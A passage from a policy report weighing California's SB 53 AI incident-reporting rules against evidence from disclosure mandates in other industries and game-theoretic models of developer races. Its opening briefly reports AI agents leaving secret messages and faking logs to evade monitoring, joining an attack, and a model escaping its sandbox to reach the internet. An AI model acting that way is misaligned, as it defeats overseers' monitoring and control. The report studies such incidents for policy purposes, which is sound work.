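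The OpenAI decision is a closer call than it looks. At the end of August, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published an investigation that found OpenAI's agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack. Faking logs is a way of deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring, the only category of incident that doesn't require harm. The exception for evaluations may not apply, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI designed this one to elicit hacking. OpenAI could still argue that the behavior didn't show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow spoke before the investigation came out, and the office hasn't published its reasoning.

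Anthropic has a stronger case for not reporting, since it found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents.

These gaps make it hard to tell from 2026 how much mandatory reports harm developers competitively. The developer first decides whether an event qualifies, and if it wrongly decides that one doesn't, the state may never hear of it. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

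The disclosures were voluntary to different degrees. Anthropic chose to publish. OpenAI identified itself only after the victim had gone public, and it let METR and Redwood investigate on the condition that they not examine how well the company had responded. They could study only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. The German case became public through the press.

Nobody seems to have documented a lost customer, a canceled contract or a successful lawsuit resulting from any of these disclosures. That is only weak evidence that they were harmless, because customers rarely announce why they leave and the few months since July are a short time for a lawsuit to succeed. Strong revenue growth isn't conclusive either, because a company can grow quickly and still grow more slowly than it would have without the bad news.

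The documented consequences are political and internal. OpenAI received Bonta's subpoena and demands for records from members of Congress. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026) adds that the largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But OpenAI paused mainly because its test systems were unsafe, and it would have had much the same reason to stop if the hack had stayed secret.

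No Chinese developer seems to have disclosed a similar event. KQED pointed out in July that a lack of disclosures from other developers, including Chinese ones, doesn't mean their models have had no such incidents. Google and Meta had not disclosed any at that point either.

### What data breaches cost the companies that disclose them

The closest measured comparison to reporting an AI incident is announcing a data breach. In 2003, California became the first state to require companies to tell people when hackers had taken their personal data, and every other state has since followed. Researchers measure the effect of these announcements with event studies, which compare a company's share price in the days around an announcement with the price they would expect from the wider market's movements.

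| Study | What it measured | Average loss of market value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2004), *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* | Two days after an announcement | 2.1 percent |
| Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* | Around the day of the announcement | About 0.6 percent |
| Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* | The month of discovery, for attacks the company disclosed | 0.7 percent |
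| The same study | The month of discovery, for attacks the company hid and outsiders revealed | 3.6 percent |

The 2.1 percent comes from breaches before the disclosure laws, when companies mostly announced attacks they couldn't hide. Acquisti and colleagues also found that the loss shrank and was no longer statistically significant within days.

A fall in share price can reflect expected fines and repair bills, so sales are a closer measure of business lost to rivals. Kamiya and colleagues (2021) found in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* that sales growth fell at large firms and at retailers after attacks that exposed customers' financial information. Bad news can therefore reduce a company's sales, at least where the victims are its own customers. In the AI cases of 2026 the victims were mostly other companies, so the effect on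 sales is probably weaker.

All these studies measure public announcements, which makes them a poor guide to SB 53's confidential reports except as an upper limit. They are more useful for working out why a developer would report at all. Take a developer worth $500 billion and assume that the 2018 averages apply to it:

- If it publishes the incident, it loses 0.7 percent, or $3.5 billion.
- If it stays silent and there is a 20 percent chance that outsiders find out, it loses 20 percent of 3.6 percent on average, or $3.6 billion.
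- If it reports confidentially, the chance of discovery is the same, and investors then treat it like a company that disclosed, it loses 20 percent of 0.7 percent on average, or $700 million.

SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million makes no visible difference to any of these figures. If developers have a reason to report, it is the risk of getting caught hiding something. The example somewhat overstates that risk, because Amir and colleagues think companies hide the more severe attacks, so part of the gap between 0.7 and 3.6 percent reflects worse attacks rather than concealment. A developer that thought its secret was safe would do better to say nothing, with or without the law.

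### OpenAI's proposal of August 2026

On 21 August OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It had opposed SB 1047 and didn't back SB 53 until after Newsom signed it. According to The Next Web, OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information.

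That definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face but not the secret messages and faked logs inside OpenAI's own systems, which worried outside researchers at least as much. It might not have covered the hijacked German website either, if no confidential information was at stake. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), OpenAI's statement of 9 September, goes a little further. It proposes requiring developers to send prompt written notice to any organization whose protected systems their models had materially accessed, altered or destroyed without authorization. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents but is still working out which ones.

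Notifying the victim of an incident does the developer little competitive harm, because the notice doesn't go to customers or competitors. But the victim can publish what it learns, so the developer would lose control over when the bad news comes out.

OpenAI's motives are open to question. By August it had already received bad publicity, and a stronger law would expose its rivals to the same. A Business Insider journalist cited by The Next Web argued that the company could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. If he is right, an incident can help sell a model. Still, Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode AI and a critic of OpenAI's conduct during the SB 53 debate, welcomed the company's request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers.

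Covering models in training would also widen the difference in how the law affects American and foreign developers. California can claim authority over a Chinese model that Californians use, but it would find it much harder to do so for one that exists only on servers in Hangzhou.

The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and no amendment to the incident rules seems to have followed. Newsom signed the two auditing laws on 9 September (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026), but neither deals with incident reports. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites AI agents that defeated security protocols, but it only calls for experts to consider a shutoff mechanism and independent audits (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still listed getting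 the government enough information about serious incidents as one of the things California needs to do.

### Whether reports help other developers

Supporters of reporting argue that it saves developers from repeating one another's failures. In April an early version of Anthropic's Mythos broke out of an isolated system, as a researcher had challenged it to do, and then reached the wider internet on its own. A few months later, OpenAI's models escaped through a service that fetches software packages. Other developers probably have a similar service, and a detailed warning could have prompted them to check it. The Next Web quotes a Google DeepMind employee who called the breakouts a wake-up call to harden training environments. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own cases within days of OpenAI's.

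Shared incident reports could save developers more time than they take to write. Suppose each developer has a 25 percent chance each year of an incident that forces a two-week pause, as OpenAI's did. The expected loss is 3.5 days a year. If shared reports prevented a third of these incidents, each developer would save a little over a day a year on average. The probabilities are guesses, but writing a one-page report doesn't delay training by a day.

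Breach notification laws also appear to have some benefit. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, compared states before and after they adopted these laws and found that the laws cut identity theft by about 6 percent on average. Customers who were notified could protect themselves, and the prospect of embarrassment gave companies a reason to prevent breaches.

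Both effects depend on people hearing about the incident, but SB 53 keeps incident reports secret, which protects the developer from lost sales and stops its competitors from learning what went wrong. The statute allows officials to share reports with other parts of government but doesn't mention other developers, who will get only an anonymized summary once a year. So far, the industry has learned about escaped models almost entirely from disclosures that California law didn't require.

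## Evidence from disclosure mandates in other industries

Nobody can yet measure what SB 53's disclosures cost developers, because the law has been in force for less than a year and binds only a handful of companies. A controlled comparison would need similar companies that the law doesn't cover, but the large American developers all became subject to it on the same day, and the companies outside it are much smaller or based in China.

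Older disclosure mandates are easier to study than those for AI. Governments have made companies publish their accounts, patent applications, drug trial results and the chemicals they pump into gas wells. Economists have compared thousands of firms under these rules with firms that faced weaker ones or none.

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences. Suppose firms under a new mandate cut their research spending by 5 percent while similar firms outside it cut theirs by 3 percent. The estimated effect of the mandate is only the extra 2 percentage points, because whatever caused the 3 percent fall probably affected both groups. This works only if both groups' spending would have changed by the same percentage without the mandate, and critics can usually question that assumption.

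### How disclosure turns into a cost

*Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation* (Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke, 2019) describes three ways disclosure can impose a proprietary cost on a firm. Competitors may enter a market that disclosure shows to be profitable, or attack a firm that it shows to be weak. They may copy the firm's research. Customers and suppliers who can see a firm's profit margins may bargain harder.

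The cost of disclosure affects a firm's decisions long before it discloses anything. Suppose a company is considering two projects, one costing €5 million and the other €8 million, and each would bring in €10 million if no competitor noticed its success. If the company must publish its accounts, and this attracts a competitor that cuts each project's revenue to €7 million, the first project's profit falls from €5 million to €2 million. The second would lose €1 million, so the company never starts it. The mandate costs the company €3 million in profit on the first project and €2 million on the second, and the public loses whatever the second would have produced.

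A company that must publish its accounts can also read its competitors' accounts, and what it learns offsets part of the loss from disclosing its own. A mandate therefore hurts a company most when the company has to reveal a lot and learns little about its competitors.

Companies' complaints are a poor guide to how much disclosure hurts them competitively. In a survey that Breuer and colleagues cite, 61 percent of private European firms worried that competitors would look at their financial statements, and 48 percent had downloaded a competitor's. The worry is evidently reasonable, but managers who dislike scrutiny for other reasons can also use it as an excuse, so economists look at what firms do after a mandate takes effect.

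### Company accounts in Europe

EU law requires companies with limited liability to publish full accounts, including an income statement and a report on their strategy and research. Each country can exempt smaller private companies, which then publish little more than a shortened balance sheet. Exempt companies still have to prepare full accounts for their owners, so the exemption changes what competitors can see but barely changes the paperwork. The exemption is therefore a good test of proprietary costs.

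The thresholds affect industries differently. A country that exempts firms with fewer than 50 employees will exempt more of an industry that runs on machines than of one that needs many workers. Breuer and colleagues used these differences to compare industries in up to 26 countries between 2000 and 2018. They calculated how many firms each country's thresholds would cover if each industry had the same mix of firm sizes in every country, so that a local boom couldn't distort the comparison. Their innovation data came from a confidential official survey, so firms had no reason to hide anything from competitors.

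When the mandate covered an extra 10 percent of an industry's firms, the share of firms that innovated fell by 1.8 percentage points, from an average of 38 percent. The average firm's spending on innovation fell by 16 percent. The industry's total spending didn't fall, because increases at a few mostly larger firms offset the cuts at many others.

Breuer and colleagues then separated the effect of a firm's own reporting from that of reporting by related firms, such as suppliers and competitors. This increased the estimated negative effect of a firm's own reporting from 1.8 to 2.3 points, while reporting by related firms had a positive effect. Firms also developed fewer innovations of their own under the mandate, but they didn't imitate any less.

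Germany provided a second test. Before 2007, the country barely enforced the rule, and only 5 to 10 percent of companies complied. After a reform, compliance rose above 90 percent and the accounts of more than 900,000 firms became public for the first time. The reform didn't apply to businesses whose owners have unlimited liability, so the researchers compared local markets with many limited companies to markets with few.

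Innovation fell in the markets that the reform affected most, and so did total spending. The fall was largest in markets with only one or two firms, which had been able to hide how profitable their niche was and had no local competitors to learn from. Profit margins also fell, which fits the idea that disclosure gave away some of the rewards of innovation.

The main measure counts anything new to the firm as an innovation, which is a low bar, and the results for patents are mixed. The German reform also came just before the financial crisis. Breuer and colleagues found that firms that depended on a troubled bank didn't explain the result. The crisis is less of a problem for their European figures, which don't rely on changes over time.

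### Patent applications in the United States

Before 2000, the American patent office published an application only when it granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average. Rejected applications stayed secret. The American Inventors Protection Act of 1999 required the office to publish applications after 18 months. Twenty-six Nobel laureates wrote to the Senate to oppose this, arguing that it would harm inventors and reduce the flow of inventions.

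Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2022), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, tested that prediction with 316,563 American applications from 1998 to 2003, each with a "twin" application for the same invention in Europe. The European office already published applications after 18 months, so the twins show what would have happened to the same inventions without the change. The 2022 paper put the gain in speed at about two years, and the version published in 2023 revised this to about one and a half.

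Later patents cited the American applications 14.7 percent more often over ten years, and the citations arrived sooner. Inventors produced fewer near-duplicate inventions and abandoned fewer applications. Firms' research spending rose by about 4 percent for every 16 months by which the law brought forward the publication of their patents. The researchers compare this to raising the American tax credit for research from 20 to 26 percent.

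The laureates seem to have been wrong about the total, though the study has limits. Examiners add some citations themselves and can find a published application more easily than a secret one, so citations somewhat overstate learning. The twins also leave out the inventors who cared most about secrecy, because the act let applicants opt out if they gave up foreign protection, and those who did had no European twin. The research spending result instead compares firms in fields where patents took longer to grant with firms in faster fields, and the slow fields may have been growing for other reasons.

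Innovation can also fall at some firms even when the average rises. Kim and Valentine (2021), in *The innovation consequences of mandatory patent disclosures*, studied the same act and grouped firms by how much they revealed and how much they learned from rivals. Innovation rose at firms whose rivals now revealed more, and fell at firms whose own disclosures reached competitors.

Publication can also help the firm that discloses. Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, found that biomedical inventors became more likely to license an invention before receiving the patent. Presumably buyers found it easier to judge an invention they could read about.

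### Drug trial results

A drug company that publishes a failed trial saves its competitors the cost of repeating it. American law has required companies to publish results from some trials since 2007, but the rules were vague and enforcement was weak. In 2017 the Food and Drug Administration's "Final Rule" clarified the requirement and extended it to more trials, including those of drugs that never reach the market.

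Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues found in *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development* that companies published more after the disclosure rule. The share of unsuccessful Phase 2 trials (which test whether a drug works in up to several hundred patients) with published results two years after completion rose from 60 to 75 percent. But the median Phase 2 trial also lengthened from about 700 days to about 900, and the share of early safety trials that led to another trial of the same drug within a year fell from almost 70 percent to below 50 percent.

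The researchers think companies were waiting to learn from one another, and a simplified version of their model shows why they would. Suppose a trial costs $30 million and has a 40 percent chance of a success worth $100 million, so running it now is worth $10 million on average. A competitor is already testing a similar drug. If the competitor's trial succeeds, the company's own chance rises to 70 percent and its trial is worth $40 million on average. If the competitor's trial fails, the company's chance falls to 20 percent, so it skips its trial and saves the $30 million.

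Waiting is worth 40 percent of $40 million, or $16 million, and $14.4 million if the delay reduces that value by a tenth. If the competitor keeps its result secret, waiting is worth only $9 million, so the company starts immediately. A disclosure mandate can therefore slow a whole industry even if no firm steals anything from another.

After the rule, universities and other non-industry sponsors published about 60 percent of their results within two years, up from about 20 percent, but their trials slowed much less than companies' trials or not at all. This suggests that competition between companies, rather than paperwork, caused the delay.

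Still, the main comparison is between trials before and after 2017, and the slowdown began in 2015 and 2016. Companies already knew by then that the rule was coming, but something else could also have contributed. The better evidence is that companies were slowest where many similar trials had finished but not yet reported, a pattern that appeared only after the rule took effect. The pattern also holds if the data stop in March 2020, before the pandemic could disrupt trials.

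*Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) found that the 2007 law raised the chance that a company would suspend a project in a given year by 4.7 percentage points, compared with an average of 11 percent. But some of that rise could have other causes. A stricter test compared diseases that mostly companies study with diseases that many academics study, because medical journals had pushed academics towards openness since 2004. The chance of suspension rose only about half a percentage point more where the share of company projects was 20 points higher.

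Abandoning a project can be the right decision. Hsu and colleagues also found that after the law, companies' investment followed their opportunities more closely and patients had fewer serious adverse reactions to the drugs. But companies started fewer projects, and some of the ones they dropped might have worked.

### Chemicals in gas wells

The disclosure mandate most like an AI safety law comes from the shale gas industry. Drillers force water, sand and chemicals into rock to release the gas. An environmental law made them disclose the chemicals, and the companies objected that the list was a trade secret.

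Fetter, Steck and colleagues (2018) could test that claim in *Learning by Viewing?* because they had complete records of the chemicals from before disclosure began. After the law took effect, companies' mixtures became more alike, in a way that suggests they copied one another. Companies that chose carefully whom to copy got more productive wells. The most productive companies, whose mixtures others copied most, innovated less.

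The law requiring gas drillers to disclose their chemical mixtures was meant to protect the public, but it also gave away commercially valuable information. A law's safety aims therefore don't guarantee that it is harmless. However, the mixture is a large part of how a driller extracts gas, so it corresponds to a developer's training method, which SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose.

### Who loses and who gains

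| Mandate | Firms that reveal | Firms that learn | Industry as a whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accounts (Breuer and colleagues) | Innovate less | Innovate more | Total spending unchanged |
| Patent applications (Hegde and colleagues; Kim and Valentine) | Innovate less if competitors read their disclosures | Innovate more | Faster spread of ideas, more research |
| Drug trials (Cunningham and colleagues; Hsu and colleagues) | Loss not measured directly | Wait for results and drop weak projects | Slower, with fewer but better-chosen projects |
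| Gas well chemicals (Fetter and colleagues) | Leaders innovate less | Get better wells by copying | Gain now, possible loss later |

Three of the four mandates hurt the firms that disclosed valuable information and helped the firms that read it. The effect on the whole industry is usually much smaller than the effect on those firms, and for patents it is positive. Studying only the firms under a mandate therefore overestimates the damage to the industry, while an industry total does not show the losses at particular companies.

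The evidence on size is less consistent. In the European accounts study, firms with fewer than 50 employees suffered most. The number of innovating firms with 250 or more employees didn't fall significantly, and those firms spent more in total. But in shale gas, the leaders lost. The explanation may be that a firm's loss depends on how much it knows that its competitors don't. A small firm alone in a profitable niche and the best driller in a state both have valuable secrets.

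The design of the rule may also explain the European result. The largest firms always had to publish their accounts, so tightening the thresholds gave them more information about other firms without requiring them to disclose anything new. Breuer and colleagues couldn't tell whether that explains the result or whether large firms are better at using what they learn. SB 53 does the opposite, putting the heavier duties on the largest developers and letting smaller ones read what they disclose.

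### How far the results carry over to AI

The biggest difference between AI developers and the firms in these studies is what they disclose. Patents describe inventions and financial accounts show which lines of business are profitable, while safety frameworks mostly describe procedures that wouldn't make a competitor's models more capable. Disclosure therefore probably harms AI developers' competitive position much less than the studies found for other firms.

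Competitors learn less from vague disclosures. *The Effect of Patent Disclosure Quality on Innovation* (Dyer, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) compares patents handled by American examiners who differ in how clearly they require applicants to describe their inventions. Patents from lenient examiners contained poorer descriptions and led to less follow-on innovation. SB 53 requires summaries and allows redactions, so competitors probably learn less from its documents than from a badly written patent.

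Some competitive harm remains, however. European firms' accounts contain no technical instructions, but publishing them still discouraged firms from innovating, because accounts show competitors which areas to pursue. A test score or a new risk threshold could give an AI developer's competitors similar information, especially if it concerns a model that the public can't use yet.

Timing matters more for models already on sale. The patent act gave competitors information at least a year and a half early, while a transparency report under SB 53 can come out on the same day as the model, when anyone can start testing it. The German firms that lost most also had almost no competitors and could keep their success quiet, whereas OpenAI, Google and Anthropic watch one another closely and advertise their results. Both differences lower the estimate of how much disclosure hurts frontier developers.

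Frontier AI developers also have less reason than drug companies to wait for competitors' results. A drug company can learn something about its own drug from a competitor's failed trial, but a report that one company's model can't help build a bioweapon is almost no help in predicting whether another company's next training run will succeed. A frontier developer that waited would also lose sales every week. The drug studies therefore probably overstate how much disclosure would slow AI developers down.

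The patent studies are too optimistic as a guide to AI, however, at least for the rare passage in a safety framework that contains something worth copying, because inventors have legal protection that AI developers lack. Inventors who publish a patent application can still stop others from using the invention once they have the patent, and the 1999 act let them claim royalties for the period between publication and grant. When a developer publishes a useful idea in a safety framework, any competitor can use it.

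Foreign rivals raise the estimate of competitive harm the most. In the studies, most firms that lost information also gained some, and when they didn't, another firm in the same country often benefited. Breuer and colleagues count only gains within the same country and industry, so they leave out gains to foreign firms. A Chinese developer not covered by SB 53 can read every published framework without publishing its own.

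Suppose three American developers have each found a different technique worth one month of progress, and a Chinese developer has found none. Each American company is a month ahead of the Chinese one. If a law made all three publish their techniques, each would gain two months from the other two, and the Chinese company would gain three. American AI would be two months further along, but its lead would be gone. The law would still look like a success in a study that measured only American innovation.

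The German results are the closest parallel. Total industry spending held up in the European comparison, where the total included other firms' gains, but it fell in individual local markets, probably because some of the benefit went to firms elsewhere. The relevant figure for the gap between countries is therefore the loss to the firms that reveal, before subtracting what others gain. In the European study that loss was 2.3 points, compared with 1.8 after the subtraction. The correction is about a quarter, though it could be larger for a rival that reveals nothing.

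Chinese developers choose to reveal a lot, including the weights of many of their best models, and American developers can study those with or without SB 53. The law gives Chinese developers more to read, though little that would help them build a stronger model, and doesn't make them publish more than they already do.

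## Effects on racing between firms

A disclosure can change how a rival behaves even if the rival copies nothing from it. A developer that can see its rivals taking care could have less reason to cut corners, while one that learns it is close behind the leader could hurry and check less. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the disclosure concerns safety practices or capabilities.

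### How disclosure could reassure

Suppose two developers each choose between being careful and cutting corners, and neither can see the other's choice. The table gives one developer's payoff in arbitrary units.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer is careful | 4 | 0 |
| Developer cuts corners | 3 | 2 |

Two rival developers both do best if both are careful, perhaps because an accident at either company would lead to harsh regulation of both. If only one is careful, it does worst, because it loses customers to its faster rival and still suffers if the rival has an accident.

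If the developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is careful, being careful is worth 2 on average and cutting corners is worth 2.5, so it cuts corners. At 80 percent, being careful is worth 3.2 and cutting corners 2.8, so it takes care. The two options are worth the same when the chance is two thirds. A disclosure that raised the developer's estimate from 50 to 80 percent would therefore make it safer, even if no law set a safety standard.

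However, the rival has to believe the disclosure. A corner-cutter in this game gets 3 if its rival is careful and 2 if its rival cuts corners too, so it gains by pretending to be careful. Suppose half of all developers are careful and nine in ten of those publish a convincing safety framework. If nine in ten corner-cutters also publish one, a rival that reads a framework still estimates a 50 percent chance that its publisher is careful. If the risk of getting caught reduces the share of corner-cutters who publish to two in ten, the estimate rises to 82 percent.

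SB 53 makes lying riskier by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk and by protecting whistleblowers. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a large developer must let employees who work on critical safety risks report violations anonymously within the company, and must update them monthly on its investigation. But lawmakers removed contractors from these protections, and California doesn't require an outside audit.

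Honest disclosure can also make a rival less careful. If a company's framework reveals that it doesn't test for dangerous capabilities, a rival that had thought the company was 80 percent likely to be careful might lower that estimate to 50 percent and take fewer precautions itself. Laws like SB 53 reassure developers only if the practices they reveal are good.

### When only a penalty would help

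Reassurance fails if a developer gains more by cutting corners alone than it would if both developers were careful. For example, the payoffs could change to 4 for a lone corner-cutter, 3 each for two careful developers, and 1 each for two corner-cutters, with a developer that is careful alone still getting 0. Cutting corners then yields 1 more whatever the rival does (4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, 1 instead of 0 if it isn't). In this game, a prisoner's dilemma, knowing more about the rival doesn't help, and only a penalty greater than 1 for cutting corners would make care the better choice.

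Nobody can measure these payoffs for real developers, but *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two chief executives who discussed them at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked if he would support a pause that all his rivals were certain to join, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis answered "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach.

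Hassabis's answer fits the first game, in which a developer prefers to be careful if it is sure its rivals will be. Amodei's concern about enforcement suggests that he thinks some developers are playing the second game. Neither man gave up anything by making his remark, and developers in both games would say they prefer mutual care to mutual corner-cutting.

### Whether SB 53's fine is large enough

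SB 53 comes closest to such a penalty. It requires large frontier developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Suppose a developer of Anthropic's size could release a model a week early by skipping a test it had promised to run. If the model raised sales by 10 percent, the extra week would be worth about $130 million, as in the earlier example on delays. The maximum fine would equal the gain from less than an hour and a half of that week. If the model raised sales by only 1 percent, the fine would equal the gain from about 13 hours.

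The fine matters more to a smaller company. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a week of 10 percent higher sales is worth about $1 million, roughly the maximum fine, so the fine would cancel the gain only if the state were certain to catch the violation. If the state caught one violation in four, the expected fine would be $250,000 and skipping the test would still be profitable. The largest developers face almost no financial deterrent unless they commit dozens of violations. An investigation and the news that a company had broken its own safety promises might cost it more than the fine, but California has not yet punished anyone under this provision.

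A company can also avoid the fine by changing its promise. The law doesn't specify what standards or methods a framework must contain, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out. A developer that no longer wants to run a test can remove it from the framework and publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The fine may also encourage vague frameworks, since a company that stops testing after 15 days breaks a promise to test for 20 days but probably not a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

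The duty to publish changes still helps in the first game, because rivals can see, rather than guess, whether a company has weakened its promises. It does almost nothing in the second game, because the developer would cut corners whatever it knew about its rivals.

### How information about capabilities could spur a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known argument that disclosure makes races more dangerous. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

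Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards the winner if another team succeeds. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A strong team can often win while taking full precautions if the maximum is 2, but even the strongest team can lose to a reckless one if it is 0.5.

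Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations. In the first, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the second, each team knows only its own. In the third, every team knows every team's capability. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No one knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
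| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When all teams have full information, disaster is more likely in close races. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader's capability is 0.2 above the second team's. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by dropping its own to just under 0.3. The leader therefore reduces its safety to 0.2, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. The leader wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it led by 0.8, the chance would be 20 percent.

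When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take the risks because they need luck to win. A disaster is then likely only if every team is weak, since otherwise a strong, careful team wins. In the model, secrecy is therefore safer where capability matters a lot. But in the third row of the table, where enmity is low and teams differ little in skill, full openness is safer than private knowledge.

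Frontier developers cannot be in the model's safest situation, because they know roughly how good their own models are. The useful comparison is therefore between private and public knowledge. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, found that the result of this comparison depends on Armstrong and colleagues' assumption that the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues let luck play a part, and use "decisiveness" to mean how much a lead affects the odds of winning.

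Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness, the degree to which a small lead settles the race, was high, above about 6 in the case they plot. On a scale where full safety sets a team back by 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 percent of the time at a decisiveness of 1, 65 percent at 6, and 99 percent at 50. When a small lead settles the race, two teams that discover they are nearly level both cut their precautions. If a small lead hardly matters, they gain little by doing so, and a team that discovers it is far behind has even less reason to try.

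Frontier developers currently sell competing AI models, and a company that falls slightly behind can catch up with its next release. That suggests low decisiveness, so the newer model predicts that openness about capabilities would reduce risk. If AI systems began to do most AI research, a small lead might grow quickly. Decisiveness would then rise, and the older model's warning would apply.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with examples from Cold War history, which are suggestive at best. In October 1957 the Soviet Union surprised American officials by launching Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States was close behind and launched its own four months later, after President Eisenhower gave the delayed program higher priority. This fits the model's prediction that learning of a narrow gap speeds up a race.

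The missile race is a less convincing example. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own quickly. In 1961 American officials learned that the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union only four. The United States built nearly all of its missiles after learning it was ahead, and had over 1,000 by 1965.

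### Speed and trust

Fudenberg and Koh study what happens if firms can see whether a rival has stopped advancing. In their model, two firms keep improving a technology, and each improvement raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Past a certain point, each firm would prefer to stop if the other stopped too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past that point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If there is a delay, the firm that stops falls behind until its rival finds out, and if the delay is long enough, both firms may keep advancing until a disaster happens.

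Faster news doesn't always help if firms also doubt each other. In one of the paper's numerical examples, each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that its rival is the kind that would ever stop. One period is the average time before racing ends in disaster.

| Average time for news of a stop to arrive | What the firms can do |
| --- | --- |
| More than 2.3 periods | Stop together at an agreed moment, though they may also race on |
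| Between 0.6 and 2.3 periods | Neither stops, because each waits for proof that the other has |
| Less than 0.6 periods | A firm can afford to stop first |

When news travels between firms at intermediate speeds, each firm loses little enough by waiting for proof that both are tempted to wait, but the news still arrives too late to protect a firm that stops first. A law that made developers only slightly more visible to each other could therefore do harm. The example depends on invented parameters, and the intermediate range disappears at higher levels of trust.

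SB 53 would do little to help rivals learn sooner that a developer has stopped training a model. Under the law, rivals learn about a change to a developer's safety framework within 30 days, but the developer doesn't have to announce that it has stopped training.

### What the laws make visible

SB 53 mostly requires developers to publicly disclose their safety practices, which could reassure rivals. The main information it makes public about capabilities is the summary of catastrophic risk results in the transparency report. Rivals can also get hints of what a developer expects to build from its safety framework, though its products are a much clearer guide.

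The information most likely to spur a rival concerns unreleased models, and under both SB 53 and the EU Code, developers give most of it to regulators in confidence. The warnings from theoretical models of racing therefore apply only weakly to the information these laws make public. They would apply more strongly to a law that required developers to publish the capabilities of unreleased models, or how much AI had sped up their research.

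### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race by pairing 338 online participants, each playing a company developing a technology. In every round, participants chose either Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

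Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The probability of this rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers' planned comparison of the 60 and 90 percent groups found no difference, and a participant's general willingness to take risks did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. However, the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just done so. This supports the reassurance argument, because participants who saw a rival being careful tended to be careful too, even though Unsafe paid more in every round.

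The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their planned comparison had failed, and they warn against reading it as cause and effect.

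Disclosure laws change how much rivals know about each other, but all participants in the experiment could see their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would have behaved more or less safely with less information.

### What happened to safety frameworks

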